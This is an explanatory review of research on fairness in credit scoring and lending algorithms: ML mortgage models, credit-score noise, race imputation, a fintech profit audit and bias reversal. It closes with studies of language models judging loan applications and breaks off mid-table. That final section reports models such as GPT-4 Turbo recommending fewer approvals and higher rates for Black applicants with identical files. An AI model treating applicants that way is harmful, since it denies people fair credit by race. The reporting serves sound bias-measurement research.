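Applicants' financial records differ between groups, so changing how a model uses them can help one group more than another, even when the labels are correct. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied what could happen when mortgage lenders replace a traditional statistical model with machine learning.

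Fuster and colleagues used US mortgage records linked to HMDA data, so they knew borrowers' race and whether they repaid. They predicted default with logistic regression, the kind of model used in the Boston study, and with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A borrower gains from the switch to a random forest if it predicts a lower risk of default than the logistic regression did. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than others.

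### How a better fit can hurt one group

A diagram in Fuster and colleagues' slides shows how this can happen when one group's inputs are more spread out. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers with the same average debt, but more of group B's borrowers have very low or very high debts. The old model can only fit a straight line to default rates, while the new one can fit a curve:

| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
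|---|---|---|---|
| Group A borrowers | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Group B borrowers | 450 | 100 | 450 |
| Default rate predicted by the line | 3.5% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Default rate predicted by the curve | 4% | 7% | 14% |

The line predicts an average default rate of 8.5% for both groups, while the curve predicts 8.2% for A and 8.8% for B. Only borrowers with medium debts gain from the change, and they make up 40% of group A but 10% of group B. If both groups really default at the rates in the last row, the curve is also more accurate, and the line underestimated group B's risk.

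The same curve can have another cause. Suppose default rises in a straight line with debt, but group B's default rate is 5 percentage points higher at every level. At low, medium and high debt, group A defaults at rates of 1%, 6% and 11%, and group B at 6%, 11% and 16%. The combined rates are still 4%, 7% and 14%, because group B makes up 60% of borrowers with low or high debt and only 20% of those with medium debt. The curve now partly reflects how likely borrowers at each debt level are to belong to group B. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation and the other mechanism flexibility.

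To separate triangulation from flexibility, Fuster and colleagues compared models with and without race. In the example, adding a group column to the straight-line model corrects every prediction if the cause is triangulation. If the cause is flexibility, the model still predicts more than 8% for borrowers with medium debts, whose real rate is 7%. In the mortgage data, they attributed the wider disparities mainly to flexibility, so stopping the model from inferring race would have prevented little of the effect. The size of each contribution depends on whether one adds race or flexibility first, but they say in their VoxEU column that the order did not affect their qualitative results.

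### Higher rates but more approvals

Fuster and colleagues also simulated how lenders would use the predictions, and found that machine learning widened differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups. They expected approvals to rise in every group, even though average rates could go up for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Later papers have not always reported this correctly. One cites the study as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups, while the VoxEU column says that machine learning benefits these groups.

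The models in the simulation learned from loans that lenders had made, so the simulation has the usual problem of selective labels. It also doesn't show what happened at any real lender that switched models.

### Why a noisy score hurts good applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021) argue in *How Costly is Noise?* that credit scores contain more random error for minority and low-income applicants. This error makes scores too high for some people and too low for others, even if they are right on average.

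Let $\theta$ be an applicant's true creditworthiness and $s = \theta + u$ her score, where $u$ is random error. If applicants like her have average creditworthiness $\mu$, and everything follows a normal distribution, the lender's best estimate is

$$\hat\theta = w s + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of true creditworthiness among these applicants and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the error. The noisier the score, the more weight the lender puts on the average.

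Suppose average creditworthiness is 600, with a standard deviation of 100. An applicant whose creditworthiness is 700 receives a score of 700. If the score's error has a standard deviation of 50, the lender gives the score a weight of 0.8 and estimates her creditworthiness at 680. If the error has a standard deviation of 100, the weight falls to 0.5 and the estimate to 650. A lender with a cutoff of 660 approves her in the first case and refuses her in the second, although her creditworthiness and score are the same in both.

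Noise can also help applicants who are bad risks. If someone deserves a score of 500 and gets it, his estimate is 520 with the more precise score and 550 with the noisier one. A lender with a cutoff of 540 would approve him only with the noisier score.

A group-blind model cannot use the average for an applicant's race, but it similarly uses the average for people with similar files. If a file contains little information, the prediction stays close to the average for everyone with such a file.

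### Scoring people whom lenders refused

Blattner and Nelson used credit reports for 50 million people, with race inferred from names and addresses. They defined low-income applicants as those in the bottom quarter of estimated income. To include applicants whom mortgage lenders had refused, they checked who fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. About 90% of the refused applicants had an account of some kind.

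This substitute for mortgage default identified only 35% of approved applicants who fell seriously behind on their mortgages. But it lets researchers test a score on more than just the people lenders approved.

When they tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, its AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones.

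The cause could be poor data, or a model that mostly follows the majority's patterns. To find out, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried fitting a separate model to each group, and also giving both groups equal weight in a shared model:

| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
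| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither change noticeably narrowed the gap. The separate models also used similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that the same facts predict default in both groups. Blattner and Nelson concluded that the problem lies in the data and that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix it.

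That is a fair description of the gap, but better models did improve accuracy for minority applicants. XGBoost ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked other applicants. The comparison favors XGBoost because the researchers trained it on mortgage applicants and the outcome they tested.

More recent work by Albanesi and Vamossy is more hopeful about better models. In *Credit Scores* (2024), they compared a widely used commercial credit score with their own machine-learning model. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better, and it improved these groups' standing. Fuster and colleagues found that minority borrowers were less likely to gain, but they compared two ways of using the same mortgage data rather than a new model with an existing score. Whether machine learning helps a group therefore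 depends partly on what it replaces.

### Thin files and past defaults

Some credit files predict default better than others. VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. The AUC was also 0.72 for people with a serious past default and 0.82 for people with clean files.

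Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Minority applicants more often had the less informative types, and this accounted for 46% of the difference in AUC. For low-income applicants, the figure was 53%.

They often use thin files as their example, but past defaults seem to matter more in their figures. They call a file thin if it has fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. Thin files without any default were about equally common in both groups, at 15% of non-minority applicants and 14% of minority applicants. But 11% of non-minority applicants and 24% of minority applicants had a thin file with a serious default. Nearly all of the difference in thin files therefore comes from people who had already fallen far behind on a debt.

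The rest of the AUC gap is concentrated in clean files, where the score has to predict a person's first default. Among applicants with thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some lenders fail to report missed payments to the main credit bureaus, but adding data on payday loans did not help. Another possibility is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any credit file.

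### How much of the approval gap comes from noise

To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the borrowers at lenders' cutoffs were, which the Boston study could not measure. They used the timing of bank exams. Regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in lower-income neighborhoods, and banks make more loans there just before an exam. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three default, borrowers at the cutoff have a default rate of 30%.

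Among people refinancing their homes, the rate at the cutoff was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, their rate should have been lower. But the standard errors are 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, so the test could have missed a substantial difference.

Blattner and Nelson then built a model of mortgage lending that matched these default rates, along with approval rates and credit scores. In the model, the error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. They calculated what would happen if scores became as precise for each disadvantaged group as for everyone else, with no change in anyone's true risk:

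| Share of applicants | Minority, now | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, now | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Refused despite being good enough risks | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Approved despite being too risky | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Lenders approve 54.5% of non-minority applicants in the model, so the gap falls from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. The remainder comes from differences in the underlying risk of default.

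Equally precise credit scores would cut the disparity in minority approval rates by about half, but they would narrow the low-income approval gap by only 0.8 percentage points, from 17.8 to 17.0. The paper's abstract applies the one-half figure to disadvantaged groups in general. Lenders would also wrongly refuse more low-income applicants, because more precise scores mostly help lenders identify low-income applicants whom they should not have approved. The estimates for low-income applicants are less certain because the regulatory exams had a weaker effect on lending to them.

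### The same score, different default rates

Blattner and Nelson had to infer race, and they studied only mortgage applicants. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, which gave them self-reported race for people throughout the population. They tested VantageScore 4.0, a later version of the same score.

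Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some account in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The score therefore understated Black borrowers' risk relative to white borrowers'. It also understated the risk of people from poor families, 54% of whom fell behind, compared with 43% of people from rich families with the same score.

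These figures include unpaid phone, utility and medical bills, so they are not default rates on new loans. Including these bills helps because the researchers could observe them even for people whom lenders had refused.

The result confirms what Federal Reserve researchers had found in credit records from 2003. In 2022 the company behind VantageScore reported no such difference, but it used the racial makeup of ZIP codes instead of individuals' race. In their 2026 revision, Bakker and colleagues reproduced the company's result and showed that it came mainly from using ZIP codes. They also estimated that the gap between Black and white people's average scores would grow from about 100 points to 130 if scores reflected this difference in risk.

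If Black applicants with a given score are riskier on average, some of the denial gap that remains after controls for credit score may reflect risk rather than unequal treatment. Bhutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the race-blind underwriting systems.

### Noise and average error

A score can be unfairly noisy for Black borrowers, meaning that it separates individuals poorly, and still be too generous to them on average as a group.

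Suppose 100 Black and 100 white borrowers all have a score of 650, which implies a 54% chance of falling behind, the average for all 200. This is 7 percentage points too low for the Black borrowers as a group, because 61 of them will fall behind. But the score does not distinguish those 61 from the 39 who will keep up their payments.

A model that used race would correct the average error by raising the predicted risk to 61% for all 100 people, which would make those 39 look even riskier. A model with more information about each person could reduce the noise, lowering the estimate for many of the 39 and raising it for many of the 61.

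In a second test, Bakker and colleagues compared people who did not fall seriously behind in the four years after they were scored. Black people in this group had scored 71 points lower on average than white people. The gap was about 13 points among people with no late payments from 1997 to 2020. The score is therefore too harsh on Black borrowers when we compare people who went on to repay, even though it is too generous to them when we compare people with the same score. When groups repay at different rates, no score can pass both tests unless it predicts perfectly.

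Noise can produce different default rates at the same score even when its errors average zero in both groups. Suppose average creditworthiness is 700 in group A and 600 in group B, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50 in both. By the earlier formula, people with a score of 650 have an average true creditworthiness of 660 in group A and 640 in group B. Many of the people with that score in group B are weaker borrowers whose scores came out too high, while many in group A are stronger borrowers whose scores came out too low. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show the same effect. The pattern that Bakker and colleagues found may therefore result partly from noise.

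The papers disagree less than their citations suggest. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper as finding no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants. The 2021 version reports different default rates at the same score, but argues that the difference need not come from a biased score.

### What the newer data revise

The newer data point to missed payments more than thin files as the source of the gap in credit scores. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, Black people had an average of 10 accounts on their credit reports and white people had 11. About 94% of Black 30-year-olds had a credit file, compared with 91% of all 30-year-olds. Differences in how people first got credit explained only 1% of the gap in scores, while missed payments explained 65%. By age 30, 73% of Black people had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account, compared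 with 36% of white people. The most common source was unpaid bills, such as phone and electricity bills.

Blattner and Nelson worried that unequal access to credit could perpetuate itself, because people whom lenders refuse have fewer chances to build a credit record. Evidence from Bakker and colleagues suggests that many young adults miss payments first, which later restricts their access to credit. Bakker and colleagues also doubt that discriminatory loan terms cause most of these missed payments, because phone and utility companies offer fairly standard terms. Differences in income and wealth explain at most about a third of the gap in repayment. The researchers did not test directly for discrimination by lenders, and they point out that their findings do not rule it out.

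Short credit histories still matter for young people. At age 25, Black people were 23% more likely to fall behind than white people with the same score. The difference shrinks by age 30, as missed payments reach the credit file, but never disappears. Coots and colleagues found that a fintech lender's model also underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

A lender that knows its predictions are less certain for some applicants could send those applications to an underwriter. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this could leave some groups waiting longer and more dependent on individual officers' judgment, while others get quick and consistent decisions. They think it is legally safer, at least in the UK, to show the underwriter the prediction along with a warning that it is uncertain.

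Either approach works better if the underwriter has information that the credit model lacks. In Blattner and Nelson's lending model, making lenders rely on credit scores alone raises the share of minority applicants they wrongly refuse from 9.7% to 14.0%, and the share of low-income applicants from 6.2% to 12.6%. An underwriter who sees only the same thin file as the credit model has little basis for improving on the score.

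## A fintech lender's repayment records: errors in both directions

When a lender automates every decision, no underwriter can override the credit model, so the model's errors directly affect approvals and interest rates. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, by Madison Coots, Robert Bartlett, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel (version dated December 2025), audits a large US lending platform that works this way, using loan data the platform gave them. Coots and colleagues found that the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much.

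The main data set contains 79,251 three-year unsecured personal loans from 2019. The average loan was about $9,400, at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 19.6%. For each loan, the data include the borrower's monthly payments, the lender's target return, and every variable in the platform's risk model. A second set covers 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refusals and offers that applicants turned down.

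The model does not use race or gender, so, as Tenev warned, the usual regression would find no effect of either once it controlled for all of the model's inputs. The auditors needed a test that compares loan prices with what borrowers later repaid.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The platform could not lawfully ask applicants for their race or gender. It estimated gender from first names, and race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which regulators have also used. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how it works. For someone with surname $s$ who lives in area $a$, the probability of belonging to group $g$ is

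$$P(g \mid s, a) = \frac{P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g' \mid s)\,P(a \mid g')}$$

In the census, 22.22% of people named Smith are Black, and 6.03% of Black adults live in California. Multiplying the two gives 0.0134. Adding up the same product for all six racial and ethnic groups gives 0.0806. Dividing 0.0134 by 0.0806 gives a 16.6% chance that a Smith in California is Black. This is lower than for Smiths nationally because Black adults are less likely than adults in most other groups to live in California. The CFPB used neighborhoods of a few blocks where it could, instead of whole states.

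The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It would be inaccurate if, for example, Black people named Jones clustered in one neighborhood. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a proposed improvement that uses voter files to count surnames and locations together.

Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, found that BISG predicted reported race better than surnames or addresses alone. When the CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race, the method's AUC for identifying Black applicants was 0.95. But for 40% of the Black applicants, the estimated probability of being Black was below 50%.

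These errors matter because Coots and colleagues mostly used the probabilities as weights, so a borrower with a 60% chance of being Black counts as 0.6 of a Black borrower. The CFPB's tables imply that only about half of the total weight for Black applicants fell on people who had reported being Black. An average for "Black borrowers" calculated this way would be based roughly half on other people. It would show about half of any real difference, provided that the people the method misjudges resemble the rest of their own group.

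In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in small-business lending, where BISG's errors shrank measured racial gaps in approval rates by 43%. They also found that the errors were related to socioeconomic status. If BISG is most likely to misclassify Black borrowers as white when they live in affluent, mostly white neighborhoods, its average for Black borrowers will overrepresent poorer ones, which could make a repayment gap look larger.

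In some data, BISG gets the direction of a gap wrong. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, measured how often each group borrowed from fintech lenders, using Paycheck Protection Program loans whose borrowers had stated their race. BISG reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but not the one between Black and white borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez had assigned each person to the most likely group instead of using weights. Coots and colleagues tried both approaches and got similar results, but had no stated race to check them against. The platform also could not estimate race for 15% of borrowers or gender for 17%.

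### What equal returns would show

The audit uses a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender estimates risk accurately and charges enough to cover it, loans to every group should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more has paid too much for its risk.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, wants to earn 8%, and gets nothing back from borrowers who default:

| Case | Predicted default | Interest rate | Actual default | Return |
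|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer group, accurate prediction | 10% | 20% | 10% | 8.0% |
| Riskier group, accurate prediction | 20% | 35% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Risk underestimated | 10% | 20% | 11% | 6.8% |
| Risk overestimated | 10% | 20% | 9% | 9.2% |

The first two groups default at very different rates but earn the lender the same return. Comparing returns therefore avoids the problem with the default-rate test from the Boston debate. It is also sensitive to small errors, because misjudging default by one percentage point changes the return by 1.2 points.

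Real borrowers pay monthly, and some stop partway through. Coots and colleagues added up all payments from each group and calculated the internal rate of return, the rate $i$ that solves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+i)^t} = 0$$

where $C_t$ is the net amount the lender received in month $t$, which is negative when it pays out the loans. They then converted the monthly rate to an annual one:

| Borrowers | Average APR | Default rate | Annual return |
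|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than white borrowers, but the extra interest did not cover their extra defaults. A comparison of rates alone would have suggested that the platform overcharged them. Women and men paid almost the same rates, which would have looked fair in the same comparison, but women defaulted less. Women's loans therefore earned 0.8 percentage points more than men's, or about $8 a year for every $1,000 owed. They also earned more within each racial group.

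Coots and colleagues chose this test partly because US courts have accepted creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in loan prices but have rejected "market forces", such as some customers' willingness to pay more. Under that standard, a price gap that risk does not explain can be discriminatory even if nobody intended it.

### Calibration by group

To find out why returns differed, the researchers wanted to compare the platform's predicted default rates with the actual rates for each group. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same inputs, without using group membership. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would.

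The rebuilt model's default predictions were about right for men, which is a little puzzling because it overestimated women's defaults. If a model's predictions are right on average, it can't overestimate one group's defaults without underestimating another's. Some of the offsetting underestimate may be among the borrowers whose gender the platform could not infer, 12.3% of whom defaulted.

A rebuilt model might make errors that the original did not. As a check, Coots and colleagues compared borrowers with the same APR, since the platform presumably charged more when it predicted more risk. At any APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. The same errors therefore appeared in the platform's own prices. A regulator could run this check without seeing the model, because it requires only interest rates, defaults and an estimate of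 each borrower's group.

A model that averages over groups overestimates the risk of a group that repays better than its records suggest, as in Kelley and her co-authors' work on women borrowers. It also underestimates the risk of a group that repays worse than its records suggest, as Bakker and colleagues found with Black borrowers' credit scores. Coots and colleagues cite similar findings for minority-owned businesses.

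### What a group-aware model would change

When the researchers added race and gender to the inputs, the predictions matched actual default rates in every group. They then estimated how the platform's decisions would change. Using the later applications, they modeled how approval and APR depended on the group-blind risk score, and then replaced that score with the group-aware one:

| Applicants | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
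|---|---|---|
| Black | down just over 3 points | up 0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic, Asian | up about 1 point | little change |
| Men | down about 0.5 points | up 0.3 points |
| Women | up about 1.5 points | little change |

For the applicants in the data, this would mean roughly 700 fewer approvals for Black applicants and 800 more approvals for women. These figures are based on the assumption that the platform would respond to the new score exactly as it did to the old one.

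US law forbids this correction as disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that leaving the errors in place could also be unlawful, as disparate impact, because the resulting price gaps do not reflect creditworthiness. The CFPB has since ended disparate-impact claims under ECOA, which removes this legal conflict at the federal level but not the mispricing.

The audit also complicates the case for group-aware models. Anyone who supports using gender because it would give women fairer prices has to explain whether the same reasoning applies to race, where more accurate predictions would mean fewer loans for Black applicants. One could argue that the two cases differ because Black borrowers' higher default rate may itself result from discrimination in jobs or housing. But that is an argument for accepting less accurate predictions, and anyone making it would need to say who should pay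 for the losses.

### Risk aversion and shopping

Unequal returns are not always a sign of mispricing. This lender deliberately aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. If Black borrowers and men had been unusually safe, it would have accepted lower returns from them on purpose. The lender measured risk by the share of the loan it expected to lose:

$$\frac{1}{P_0}\sum_t f(t)\,(P_t - R_t)$$

Here $P_0$ is the original loan, $f(t)$ is the chance of default in month $t$, $P_t$ is the balance owed at that point, and $R_t$ is the amount the lender expects to recover. If a $9,000 loan has a 10% chance of default when $6,000 is still owed, and the lender would recover nothing, the expected loss is 6.7% of the original loan.

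The results were the opposite of what risk aversion would predict. The lender's target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of principal on their loans. The difference in losses matters more, because the targets came from the lender's own risk estimates, which may have been wrong.

Black borrowers and men might instead have been better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues used the funded loans to model how returns depend on the group-aware risk score, loan amount and APR. They then predicted returns for the later applications as if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The predicted returns were still lower for Black applicants and men. The predictions come from a simple linear model fitted to loans from years when rates were lower, so they are better evidence of the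 direction of the gaps than of their size.

Approved Black applicants accepted the platform's offer more often than approved white applicants (16.4% versus 13.4%), which also counts against the shopping explanation for race. Approved men, however, accepted slightly less often than approved women (13.8% versus 15.4%).

Timing is harder to rule out. People who borrowed in 2019 were still repaying when the pandemic began, and it may have affected some groups' incomes more than others'. A lender that priced every loan correctly in 2019 could therefore have earned unequal returns across groups. We can't use the later applications to rule this out, because their predicted returns are based on the 2019 loans.

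### Refusals outside the test

The profit test's most important limit is that it covers only loans the lender made. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses minority applicants at random and offers fair terms to the rest. If 1,000 minority applicants qualify and the lender refuses 500 of them at random, the other 500 still borrow on fair terms and their loans earn the usual return, so the lender passes the test.

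The platform automated its approvals, so it is unlikely to have done this. But the platform also used its score to decide whom to refuse, and the audit has no repayment data for those people. If the model overestimated some women's risk so much that the platform refused them, the harm to them does not appear in the 9.1% return.

The results also come from one platform. They are compatible with the higher mortgage rates that Bartlett and colleagues found for Black and Latino borrowers. Their working paper suggested that lenders charged more where competition was weak or to people who rarely shop around. The platform had to price default risk itself, so its returns reflect both mistakes about that risk and any similar overcharging, and the mistakes could have outweighed the overcharging.

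### When past bias raises a group's score

Selective labels can make a group that officers treated strictly look unusually safe. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, work out when this leads a model trained on repayment to favor that group, an effect they call bias reversal.

Suppose an officer sees an applicant's recorded details $X$ and also forms an impression $U$ that never enters the file. Let $r$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and $g$ be 1 for members of the group the officer dislikes. The officer approves if

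$$P(r = 1 \mid X, U, g) \ge c + \tau g$$

The officer judges risk correctly but demands an extra margin, $\tau$, from the disliked group. Raising $\tau$ removes the riskiest of that group's approved applicants, so the repayment rate that a model learns from the group's approved loans rises or stays the same.

Take 300 applicants in group A and 300 in group B who all have the same recorded details. In each group, 100 make a strong impression, 100 a fair one and 100 a weak one. The officer requires a 80% chance of repayment from group A and 90% from group B:

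| Impression | Would repay, in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95 of 100 | Approved | Approved |
| Fair | 85 of 100 | Approved | Refused |
| Weak | 75 of 100 | Refused | Refused |

The two groups are equally creditworthy, since 85% of the 300 applicants in each would repay. But a group-aware model trained on the approved loans predicts that 90% of group A and 95% of group B will repay. If a lender replaces its officer with this model and sets the cutoff at 92%, it approves everyone in group B and nobody in group A. The model overestimates repayment for both groups, by 5 percentage points for A and 10 for B.

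The choice of label decides whether the bias reverses. With the same officer and the same applicants, the model could learn any of these:

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among approved applicants | 90% | 95% |
| Approval, among all applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | 60% | 32% |

Rambachan and Roth prove that the last two predictions become less favorable to the disliked group as the officer's bias grows. Tenev's models learned from approvals, so they copied the bias he had added. The theorem also applies when officers favor a group. If officers had approved group B's weak applicants as a favor, the group's repayment rate in the data would have fallen to 85%, and a repayment model would have predicted lower repayment for the whole group.

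### What the reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires that lenders observe repayment only for approved applicants, and that officers hold one group to a higher standard and use information missing from the file. If officers used only the file, the applicants they approved would be no different from others with the same recorded details, and $\tau$ would not change the predictions. Rambachan and Roth show that officers may also make random errors in judgment, within limits, without changing the direction of the result. But if an officer refused half of group B's strong and fair applicants at random, 90% of the other half would repay, as in group A, and the model would favor neither group.

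The result also depends on the repayment label being fair. A bank that gave group A more time to catch up on late payments would record fewer defaults for A, and a model would learn to rate A as lower risk.

US lenders normally use group-blind models, and the direction is less certain with these. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in District 1, and that the mix of impressions is the same in both districts. A model that knows the district but not the group predicts repayment of 94.1% in District 1 and 90.3% in District 2. The average prediction is then 93.7% for group B and 90.6% for group A, so most of the reversal remains, and district, as a proxy for group, now helps B. But if the officer applied the higher bar only to B applicants in District 2, the repayment rate there would rise, and most of those who benefited would be in group A.

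Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York police records of more than 350,000 searches. They used the officers' stated reasons as the unrecorded information, deleted some searches to vary the bias against African Americans, and retrained the models each time. As bias grew, a model of who carried contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model of whom the police searched placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the effect can appear with realistic data, but not how often real decision-makers behave that way, because the researchers built the bias to match their assumptions.

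### Whether this explains the audit

Bias reversal could in principle explain the low returns on loans to Black borrowers. If the platform first trained its model on loans that officers had made, and those officers had held Black applicants to a higher standard, the model would have rated Black applicants too generously. Once the platform approved loans automatically, Black borrowers would have defaulted more often than the model predicted.

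The rebuilt model makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the error. Coots and colleagues had repayment data only for the 2019 loans, so their model learned from borrowers whom the platform had already approved automatically. It still underestimated Black borrowers' defaults on those loans. Selection by a biased officer would have made it overestimate their defaults. In the two districts, for example, 95% of approved borrowers in group B repay, but the group-blind model predicts 93.7%.

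A simpler explanation that fits the audit better is that Black borrowers defaulted more often than other borrowers with the same inputs, and the model averaged the two groups together. Adding race to the inputs corrected the error, as we would expect if this explanation is right. The audit does not show why default rates differed among people with the same inputs.

A real repayment advantage, or differences in which women accepted the platform's offers, would explain the error for women without any bias in approvals. Stricter screening of women by loan officers would produce an error in the same direction, since the women they approved would be safer than their files suggest. But no officer screened these borrowers, and the platform's model did not know their gender.

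To test directly for bias reversal, researchers would need repayment data on people the lender refused. They would also need to know which loans the platform's original model learned from, and whether people or software had approved those loans.

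## Language models asked to judge loan applications

The fintech lender's model learned from loans to the lender's own borrowers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns mainly by predicting the next word in a large collection of general text, such as web pages and books. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, a step called instruction tuning. The general text includes fair-lending laws and articles about discrimination, but not normally a lender's private files. Unlike the models in Tenev's experiment, a language model that treats applicants differently by race or sex did not learn to do so from one lender's decision labels.

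Researchers test these models by writing a loan application, changing only the detail that indicates the applicant's group, and comparing the answers. The researchers know everything the model was told about the applicant, so nobody can object, as lenders did in Boston, that the records omit credit history the decision-maker saw.

### GPT-4 Turbo in 2024

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA data. In April 2024 they sent six versions of each to GPT-4 Turbo, then among OpenAI's most advanced models. Each version described the applicant as Black or white and gave a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The researchers assigned these scores because the public data doesn't include real ones. They asked the model whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge, from 3% to 10%.

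The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files, and its interest rates for them were 35 basis points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so labeling an applicant "Black" reduced approvals about as much as lowering the credit score by 120 points. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the gap was 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 47 basis points in interest rates, and the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

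Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All seven gave Black applicants higher interest rates, and most approved them less often. One small Llama model approved every application. Across the others, the approval gap was equivalent on average to a difference of about 52 credit score points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the requests about Black applicants, even after repeated tries, but nearly all of those about white applicants. When it did answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white applicants.

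The researchers also tried weaker signals of race, and an instruction to "use no bias" placed before each question. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gaps between Black and white applicants were:

| Signal of race | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Typically Black or white name | 1.3 points | 10 basis points |
| City with the state's largest or smallest Black share | 0.3 points (not significant) | 6 basis points |
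| Race stated, with "use no bias" | about 0 | 14 basis points |

An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Two of the supporting results are weaker than they sound. An earlier version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), reports that the model agreed with real lenders on 92.3% of applications. The lenders had approved 92% of them, so a rule that approved everyone would have agreed with them about as often. The researchers also argue that charging Black borrowers more made little business sense, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on their loans about equally often. Slides with the later paper's title, by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), put the difference at 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of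 4.2, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −7 to 9 points.

The same 1,000 loans give better evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was responding to the race label itself. Its rates for Black and white borrowers with similar credit scores and debts differed by 43 basis points when the researchers disclosed race, and by about 5, which could be chance, when they withheld it. Very little of the gap therefore came from the rest of the file.

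### Eighteen models in 2026

Those models are now more than two years old, and newer ones do not show the same pattern. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, October 2026) reports 5,760 credit ratings from 18 models. Each model rated a request for a three-year, $10,000 loan from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The applicant always had an income of $50,000, a credit score of 680, $5,000 in savings and no recent late payments. Chupilkin varied the applicant's sex, race (Black or white), age, citizenship and education (degree or no degree). Every model rated each of the 32 resulting applicants ten times.

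| Comparison | Average effect on rating | 95% confidence interval | Models with a positive effect | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | +0.53 | 0.26 to 0.81 | 16 of 18 | 10 |
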